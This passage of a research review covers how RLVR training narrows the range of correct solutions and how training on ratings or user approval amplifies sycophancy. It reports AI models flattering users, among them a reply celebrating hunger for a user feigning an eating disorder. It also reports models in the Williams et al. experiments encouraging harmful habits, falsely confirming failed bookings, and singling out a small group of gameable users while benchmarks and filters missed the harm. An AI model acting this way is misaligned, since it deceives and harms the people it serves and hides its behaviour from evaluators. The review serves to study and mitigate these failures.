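Sampling a rare solution may not be enough to preserve it. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Training improved results when the model was allowed up to about 16 attempts per theorem. With several hundred attempts, the trained model proved fewer of the 200 held-out theorems than the original model.

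He and colleagues then took correct proofs from the training samples, ranked each group's proofs by their original probability, and checked which had become more probable by the end of training. The most probable proofs usually had, while the least probable almost never had. They call this rank bias. The missed-solution formula cannot explain it, because all these proofs had appeared in the groups and earned full reward. The GRPO objective does not favour probable proofs either, so they suspect that the optimiser causes the bias. The proof about expected return gives another possible reason, since it shows that outcomes gain probability in proportion to how often the model already produces them.

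Making an already likely proof more likely does little for coverage. If each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of finding a proof, 512 attempts will almost certainly find it anyway. If the chance is 1 in 512, the same number of attempts will find it 63 per cent of the time, and making the proof a fifth more likely on each attempt raises that to 70 per cent.

He and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for probable proofs by up to a quarter, leaving rare ones with nearly the full reward. This "unlikeliness reward" improved results when the model had many attempts, but made them slightly worse when it had only one or two. Taking several training steps on each batch also helped, because probable proofs soon reach the limit on how much their probability can change, and the remaining steps then act on the rarer ones. A stronger KL penalty alone stopped the decline in coverage but brought no substantial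 gain over the starting model.

### When lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO narrows the range of answers a model gives even to problems it has never solved. Those problems give no reward, so GRPO should leave the model's answers to them unchanged. They counted the distinct answers that Llama and Qwen models gave to their training questions over the course of training, and compared this with the same number of attempts by the same models before this training. On questions still unsolved, the models in training gave fewer distinct answers. Training on solved questions had apparently changed the shared weights in ways that also affected answers to the unsolved ones.

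The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of unsolved questions may differ. But the counts of solved questions support the same conclusion, since the models in training solved more than the untrained model at first and fewer later. He and colleagues, who made a single pass through their data, saw only the early lead. With 32 attempts per theorem, their model in training proved 7,860 of 9,600 theorems, and the unchanged model proved 7,707.

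When a maths question has only one correct answer, variety in a model's answers is useful only for finding it. Song and colleagues gave the model a bonus for answers it had rarely tried. With the simplest version of this bonus, the model solved more training questions but did not reliably improve on new ones. A version that also penalised frequently tried answers did better. Another version penalised repetition within a batch and gave a better balance between accuracy and variety at test time.

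Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, locates the damage in problems that the starting model solves between about 0.2 and 10 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Those groups do not reinforce the wrong answers, but they also do nothing to preserve the right one while updates from easier problems change the model. Zhou samples eight answers to each problem from the starting model and, if none is correct, uses that problem only to keep the model close to its starting point. This protects rare correct answers without making them more common. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, it improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

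### Counting the ways to be right

Unlike these experiments, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, from a Princeton team, counts the different correct solutions to one problem, using a benchmark called ModeBench. In one of its tasks, the model must make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9, using each once. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 are correct, and a program counts them as different solutions, but it counts 6 + 3 + 9 as the same solution as 3 + 6 + 9. The other tasks involve colouring graphs, writing short Python functions, choosing steps to solve an equation, and picking ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits. Each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems at each level of difficulty.

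d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. If the model always gives the same solution, the score is 0. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.18. Wrong answers do not enter the calculation, so becoming more accurate does not by itself raise or lower the score.

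The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of the five tasks, repeating every run with five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The clearest loss was in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

The diversity scores are slightly harder to compare before and after training, because they include only problems the model solves at least twice, and training can change which problems those are. The Python count does not have this difficulty. Its large fall, from 73 to 22, also cannot be dismissed as a change in wording, because the program compares what the functions return.

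Large commercial models were narrower still. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, answered 99.1 per cent of the questions on the first three levels correctly, with an average diversity of 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.57 for diversity but got an answer right on only 27 per cent of questions. Even with 512 attempts at each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found only one to four solutions, although the average problem has several hundred. The team tested only the finished versions of these models, so it could not determine what caused the narrowness.

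### Practising every solution equally

For each training problem, the team's remedy saves one example of each new correct solution the model finds, up to a limit of 16. Alongside ordinary RLVR, the model trains to reproduce the saved examples, with each solution weighted equally no matter how often the model finds it. A rare solution that the model has found once therefore stays in training, even if it never appears in a group again.

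This method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own verified answers. It preserves variety because the examples cover the different solutions evenly. In Olmo 3, by contrast, SFT on examples from two related teachers accounted for most of the lost variety.

The table shows how much the store added to each algorithm, averaged over tasks. The MaxRL algorithm gives successes more weight when they are rare.

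| Model | Algorithm | Gain in pass@8 (points) | Gain in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. GRPO | 33.7 | 0.294 |
| Falcon3-1B | Dr. GRPO | 44.2 | 0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. GRPO | 27.9 | 0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MaxRL | 30.7 | 0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | MaxRL | 13.3 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MaxRL | 15.4 | 0.088 |

Part of the gain comes from saving past successful solutions, and weighting them equally adds to it. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead weighted the saved solutions by how often the model found them, overall accuracy was about the same but diversity was lower. In graph colouring, equal weighting recovered about 0.6 more solutions per problem.

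The benefits of replay vary by task. In single runs per task with a 7-billion-parameter model, replay roughly doubled pass@8 in graph colouring, from 39.6 to 81.8 per cent, but hardly changed it for snacks, where diversity fell slightly. A KL penalty strong enough to preserve as much variety reduced accuracy on average, though it worked better than replay for Python and snacks. Replay also needs extra computation and cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds.

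In a test closer to the problem of unusual situations, the team took eight answers from a model, removed an option such as one ingredient or one colour, and checked whether any of the eight still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a usable answer left. Variety therefore helped when circumstances changed, but the test relied on the checking program rather than the model to detect the change.

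### New abilities or better use of old ones

The evidence on lost solutions is part of a wider dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems before training than after it when given 128 attempts at each.

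Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a school maths test. The original model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't extend its abilities beyond those of the original model.

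Several recent studies support the first half of that conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 published models with the ones they started from. Where the starting model often ran out of space before answering, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. For the other models, it came mainly from being right more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points.

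Yang's figure is net of problems that only the starting model solved, so equal gains and losses would cancel out. But the gross gains look doubtful too. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5 per cent still counted as gains after more sampling or a reading of the answers.

RLVR can help a model use its existing abilities better without just making it repeat its most probable answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained Qwen model write most of each answer and took a token (a word or part of a word) from its RLVR-trained version only where the two models' first choices differed. About 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, and these recovered 90.5 per cent of its improvement on a difficult maths competition. Making the untrained model favour its own most probable answers brought no consistent gain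 there. The mixture also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model, so most of the improvement in accuracy was possible without the full loss of coverage.

The claim that RLVR cannot go beyond the original model is harder to defend. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the individual steps, and that a model can then complete long chains of reasoning that were previously out of reach. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem 36 per cent of the time. The original model could already take every step, but its full solutions were too rare to show up in ordinary testing.

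Reaching that point requires some reward along the way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR stalls because problems the model fails to solve give no reward signal, and that a well-chosen sequence of problems can provide one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that search, interaction and new information can bring solutions within the model's reach, so that reward can reinforce them.

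Pass@k alone cannot settle the question, because its results at large k may depend on a few problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,024 attempts at each question from two years of the same competition. After the model was trained on maths, coverage rose for one year and fell for the other. Even a question with no success in 1,024 attempts could have a true success rate of up to about 0.29 per cent. The studies agree most clearly that typical RLVR runs on open models have mostly made existing solutions more reliable. They do not establish a limit on what longer training or better-chosen problems can achieve.

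### Why RL-Zero seemed to keep its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which went straight from pretraining to RLVR, kept 93 per cent of the base model's semantic variety. ModeBench found losses, but it measured something different. The 93 per cent figure is based on the average distance between replies over 15 tasks, including stories and summaries unrelated to most of the rewards. ModeBench tested models on the same kind of problem they had trained on and counted only correct answers.

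Average distance is also insensitive to rare solutions. If a solution makes up 2 per cent of replies, only about 4 per cent of pairs contain it exactly once, so losing it entirely would barely change the average. The ModeBench score has the same weakness, so drops in the score must mostly reflect shifts among fairly common solutions. But the ModeBench program can distinguish two graph colourings that differ by one digit, which a measure of meaning may treat as nearly identical.

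Coverage also shows little about RL-Zero. On school maths, its versions and all the other Olmo 3 models solved 94 to 97 per cent of problems within 16 attempts. Because scores this high leave little room for models to differ, and the test allowed only 16 attempts, it could easily miss the kind of loss that appears at 256.

Starting from a base model does not explain the result, because coverage still fell when Yue and colleagues applied RLVR directly to base models in their maths experiments. The length of training and the range of problems may matter more. The ModeBench runs went through the same 384 problems eight times, for 3,072 updates, while Karouzos and colleagues report about 105,000 prompts for each of the main RL-Zero versions. Two versions trained for longer. The code version kept its overall variety but lost some variety among correct programs, which is the kind of loss ModeBench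 detects.

RLVR most likely reduces the variety of correct answers on the kinds of problem it rewards, and has much less effect on unrelated writing. The 93 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain because there may be a problem with RL-Zero's prompt format. Running ModeBench on the base and RL-Zero models, with the prompts used in training, would test both explanations.

### A missed solution is not a missed patient

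ModeBench measures mode collapse but not tail neglect. In mode collapse, a model stops producing some correct solutions, such as one of two ways to solve an equation, but a student who needs the answer loses nothing. In tail neglect, a model gives the usual answer in a rare case where it is wrong, such as when a patient with an unusual illness gets the usual advice.

Coverage over many attempts is also less useful to a patient than to a mathematician with a proof checker, who can generate 256 proofs and keep the one that works. Patients usually ask once and cannot check the reply. Raising the chance of correct advice on the first attempt from 10 to 40 per cent would help them far more than preserving a correct answer that turns up once in 256 attempts.

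The closest connection to rare cases is through problems that the model almost never solves. Suppose a rare illness appears in one of every 10,000 training prompts, and the model identifies it 1 per cent of the time. In 100,000 prompts with eight answers each, the illness comes up ten times and the model writes 80 answers about it. The chance that none of them is correct is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45 per cent. In that case, training never rewards the right diagnosis, while tens of thousands of ordinary cases keep changing the same weights. Findings by Song and colleagues and by Zhou suggest that this could make the right diagnosis even less likely, but those findings come from mathematics.

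A correct diagnosis helps training only if the grading program rewards it. In maths, the program has the correct answer to unusual problems as well as common ones. In medicine, someone must first have identified the rare illness and recorded it. Otherwise, the program may reward the usual diagnosis and mark the correct one as a mistake.

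## How rewards learned from people amplify agreement

People who rate replies may reward a wrong answer because it is what they wanted to hear. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon complained that it flattered them. One user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

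Researchers call this sycophancy, which means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or good judgement requires otherwise. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### OpenAI's two accounts

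In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it added that the update had introduced an additional reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

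Before release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like the replies is a poor test for sycophancy, because users may like sycophantic replies.

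ChatGPT users could see the behaviour themselves, and OpenAI's decision to restore the old version ties it to the update as a whole. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about which parts of the update were responsible: that the new signal favoured agreeable replies, that the main reward had lost influence, and that changes which looked harmless separately did damage together. Neither account compares the update with a version that leaves out the feedback signal, and OpenAI hedged its explanation with "early assessment", "may have" and "likely".

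It is even a little unclear whether the signal was new. In its first account, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the second account to mean that this was the first time the ratings had served as an additional reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

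### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward increases sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. From the formula for the optimal policy, they derive

share agreeing after training − share agreeing before = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z

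where r is the reward, β is the training pressure and Z is the average of exp(β · r). The covariance and the average are both over the base model's replies. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average exp(β · r) than corrections do. The theorem holds for any measurable behaviour, such as refusing a request or telling a joke.

If the base model agrees with a share p of the time, the right-hand side equals

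p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among agreeing replies and m₀ is the average among corrections. At low pressure, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the change is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward. Agreement then increases if agreeing replies simply earn more on average than corrections.

Suppose raters choose a reply that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 52.5 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.525/0.475), or 0.1. If the base model agrees with the belief 20 per cent of the time, then at β = 1 the approximation gives an increase of 0.16 × 0.1, or 1.6 percentage points, and the exact formula gives almost the same result. At β = 10 the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. At β = 20 it agrees 65 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as the base model, even though the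 bias would be hard to spot in any one rater's choices.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the base model always agrees or always corrects, so training changes nothing in either case. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model that is confident in its knowledge is effectively protected. But the protection is incomplete if the model agrees even occasionally. With the same reward gap, a model that agreed once in a thousand replies before training would agree 0.7 per cent of the time at β = 20, but 96 per cent of the time at β = 100. Moderate pressure does the most damage where the base model is unsure, as it probably is on many obscure subjects and in many unusual situations.

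### How a few replies can reverse the effect

At high pressure, the average of exp(β · r) depends mostly on the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing reply earns 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn much more. Suppose one correction in twenty earns 2, perhaps because it is unusually clear and tactful. Corrections then average only 0.1. If the base model agrees half the time, its rate of agreement changes as follows:

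| Training pressure β | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 12% |

The direction reverses at β ≈ 2.9. By β = 5, the excellent corrections make up 88 per cent of replies, up from 2.5 per cent in the base model. Optimising a reward can evidently make a rare reply common if the reward reflects how good it is. It can also promote rare flattery that raters love, even when corrections receive higher rewards on average.

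### From raters' choices to the reward

A reward model learns to score agreement relative to correction by training on mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average log-odds, across mixed pairs, that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting replies. If the fit to the raters is imperfect, the bias guarantees a gap in the same direction only when it is large enough to outweigh the error.

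Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing replies beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the other tenth are so bad that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so training at very low pressure reduces agreement. Once the pressure, β, passes about 0.1, the better agreeing replies outweigh the bad ones and training increases agreement. Comparing average rewards can therefore give the wrong prediction at the pressures developers use.

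Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even if they do not share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters might also share the user's misconception and mark a correction as wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that rewards encourage sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings that way.

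### How often real rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured this bias using factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and results were similar across the three models.

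They then took several replies from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This selection method follows a slightly different formula from RLHF, but it also favours whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies.

The test confirms that the gap measured on one model's replies predicts what happens to another model's replies, but it is less informative about why the gap exists. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging style or a particular length. Shapira and colleagues also found that a published RLHF model was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it started from, but they compared only one pair of models and did not control how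 they were trained.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is

r − λ · A, with λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the example with a reward gap of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1, and the model agrees 20 per cent of the time at any pressure. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model. Within the agreeing replies, and within the corrections, the better-rated ones still become more likely, as they would without the penalty.

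The penalty removes only the increase in agreement, so a base model that wrongly agrees with one user in five will continue to do so. The developer must also know which prompts contain false beliefs and be able to detect agreement reliably. A penalized model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for instance by accepting the user's framing without endorsing the claim. Papadatos and Freedman showed earlier that subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduces sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

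### Open models were sycophantic before preference training

Rewards can amplify agreement only if the model already tends to agree. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 at successive stages of training on three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and the second measures how often it sides with the opinions in a user's self-description. The third, ELEPHANT, covers personal advice and measures whether a model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. The table averages the three models' sycophancy scores.

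| Test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The increases averaged 4.2 points. The largest increase after preference training was in Olmo 3, which sided with the user's opinion 82 per cent of the time after DPO and 94 per cent after its final reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. The datasets that triggered it most strongly were all for SFT.

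These results count against the common view that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. They are compatible with the covariance theorem, which allows training to either increase or decrease sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about feedback from users, since Olmo 3's preference pairs were mostly made by choosing a strong model's reply over a weak one's. Also, if preference training had made the models that wrote the SFT examples sycophantic, the examples may have passed that sycophancy on.

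Some of the jump in social sycophancy at SFT may be ordinary politeness. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIGS* that ELEPHANT can count warranted sympathy as a failure. A base model only continues text, so it may express sympathy less often than an assistant does.

### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first compared 11 models with human advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

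One person asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

In response to statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature, the models also affirmed the action in 47 per cent of the replies that clearly affirmed or rejected it. For a typical model, only 1,432 of 6,560 replies did either, so explicit approval made up about a tenth of all replies.

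Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model made either sycophantic or critical. Participants rated themselves on seven-point scales.

| Effect of agreeing advice, compared with critical advice | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
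|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five per cent of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreeing advice. A warmer or more mechanical tone made no significant difference to people's judgements. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

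People nevertheless preferred the agreeing advice. They rated its quality 9 to 15 per cent higher and reported more trust in its source. In the live conversations, they were 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. Many described sycophantic models as objective or fair, perhaps because the flattery is often indirect. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended for two years, to a girlfriend, that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

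The experiments establish that agreeing and critical advice have different effects, but without a neutral group they cannot show how much agreement hardened people's views and how much criticism softened them. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants who became more confident may well have been right.

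The study gives a plausible reason why user ratings would reward sycophancy, but Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of reinforcement signals. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, editor and assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

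### Agreeable is not the same as typical

A preference for agreement favours replies that vary with what users believe, whereas a preference for familiar text favours the same reply for everyone. Suppose 100 people ask whether a vaccine causes a certain illness, and half of them believe it does. A sycophantic model tells those 50 people yes and the other 50 no, so its effective number of answers across users is 2. An accurate model gives everyone the same answer, so its effective number is 1. The sycophantic model is more varied by this measure, even though it has misled half the people who asked.

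ELEPHANT includes a test of this kind, with 1,591 pairs of posts, where each pair describes the same conflict from both sides. A sycophantic model tells each person that they are not at fault. Sampling more replies to either person might not help, because the replies could differ in wording, examples and suggestions but all take that person's side.

When most users are right, sycophancy leads a model to neglect rare cases. If 95 of 100 people describe their situation accurately, a model that always accepts the user's description serves those 95 well and fails the five who need to be contradicted. A family member who plays down a patient's symptoms is one example of a user who needs to be contradicted. Correcting people more often would not solve the problem by itself, because the model has to recognize which users are wrong.

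### How sycophantic are current models?

Sycophancy remains widespread, but its measured rate depends heavily on the test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations in favour of people's initial leanings than against them, but there was no trend towards more sycophancy over time. A Stanford study described by Vladimir Gubailovsky in *TechInsider*, however, found that sycophancy was one of three known weaknesses of language models that had grown, while nearly half had disappeared after an average of 16 months.

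*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts an older finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. But *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared 17 models and found that the more capable ones were less sycophantic. Sycophancy rates ranged from 11 per cent for Google's Gemini models to 40 per cent for Mistral's, with OpenAI's GPT models at 12 per cent. Models were most sycophantic on education, at 39 per cent, and much less so on health, at 13 per cent.

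Simple factual tests may no longer detect much sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models had sycophancy scores at or near zero on older tests of whether they yield to a user's mistake, although a small sample of personal dilemmas still produced sycophantic replies. Factual sycophancy still appears in other tests. A study by UNESCO and University College London, covered in BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established climate science.

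Models can also give in gradually over a longer conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user send five messages to each of eight widely used models, adapting the pressure to the model's replies. The models tended to yield under sustained pressure. The test does not measure how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, when choosing between two versions of a scenario, kept one that had made another model fail. Even a single unjustified clause could count as a failure.

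Reducing sycophancy can make a model worse in other ways. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" replies. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to put accuracy first, the replies became colder and more dismissive of what users said about their feelings.

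## Training on user approval, on later results and on a grader's verdict

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update could not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. About five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained models on simulated user approval alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

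The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and put it in four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as smoking, gambling or theft. In another, users asked the model to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always failed without the user seeing it. The other two covered advice on whether to try something harmful and questions about politics.

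A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, training made replies like the best-rated sixteenth more likely and replies like the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. This imitates a company training its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medication from work to sell, the model called this "more like a temporary loan".

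### Harm aimed at 2 per cent of users

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users gave high ratings to replies that supported the harmful habit. The researchers tested several shares of gameable users, including 50, 10 and 2 per cent.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by a profile included with each conversation, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

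The model also learned to use less obvious clues to tell users apart. In one follow-up, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned that users who liked red, but not those who liked blue, would reward harmful replies. In another, both groups began with identical profiles and messages, so the model could distinguish them only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

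Averaging over users does not protect a small group here, because each prompt has its own optimal distribution of replies. If the profile shows which group a user belongs to, the model can treat the 2 per cent differently without losing approval from either group. These users got bad advice because the model had learned to identify them, which is the opposite of tail neglect.

The training method may have made it easier for the model to learn to target a small group of gameable users. It used the top-ranked sixteenth of replies as positive examples. If the replies that gameable users loved all ranked that high, a group that supplied 2 per cent of the conversations could supply 32 per cent of the positive examples. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the group shrank, but a group of one user in ten thousand would be missing from most rounds of training, and the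 model might never learn to target it.

### Why tests and filters missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. Scores often stayed the same even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users matched the original model's scores. The benchmark questions don't include a profile of a gameable user, so they don't trigger the harmful replies. Reading a random sample of real conversations would work better, but if 2 per cent of users were gameable, a sample of 50 would still have a 36 per cent chance of including none of them.

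Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. They did improve the benchmark scores, which made those scores a worse guide to the harm. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on a trip because of the weather.

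The experiment shows what training does when some users reward harm, but it does not measure how many users do so. No real person gave a rating, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works.

### Hearts from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models using approval from real people. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

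| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model said goodbye more often because people tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly chat. At the highest weight, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Its tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

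Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Many of the missing questions were probably pleasantries such as "How can I help you further?", but chatbots also use follow-up questions to find out whether someone's situation is unusual.

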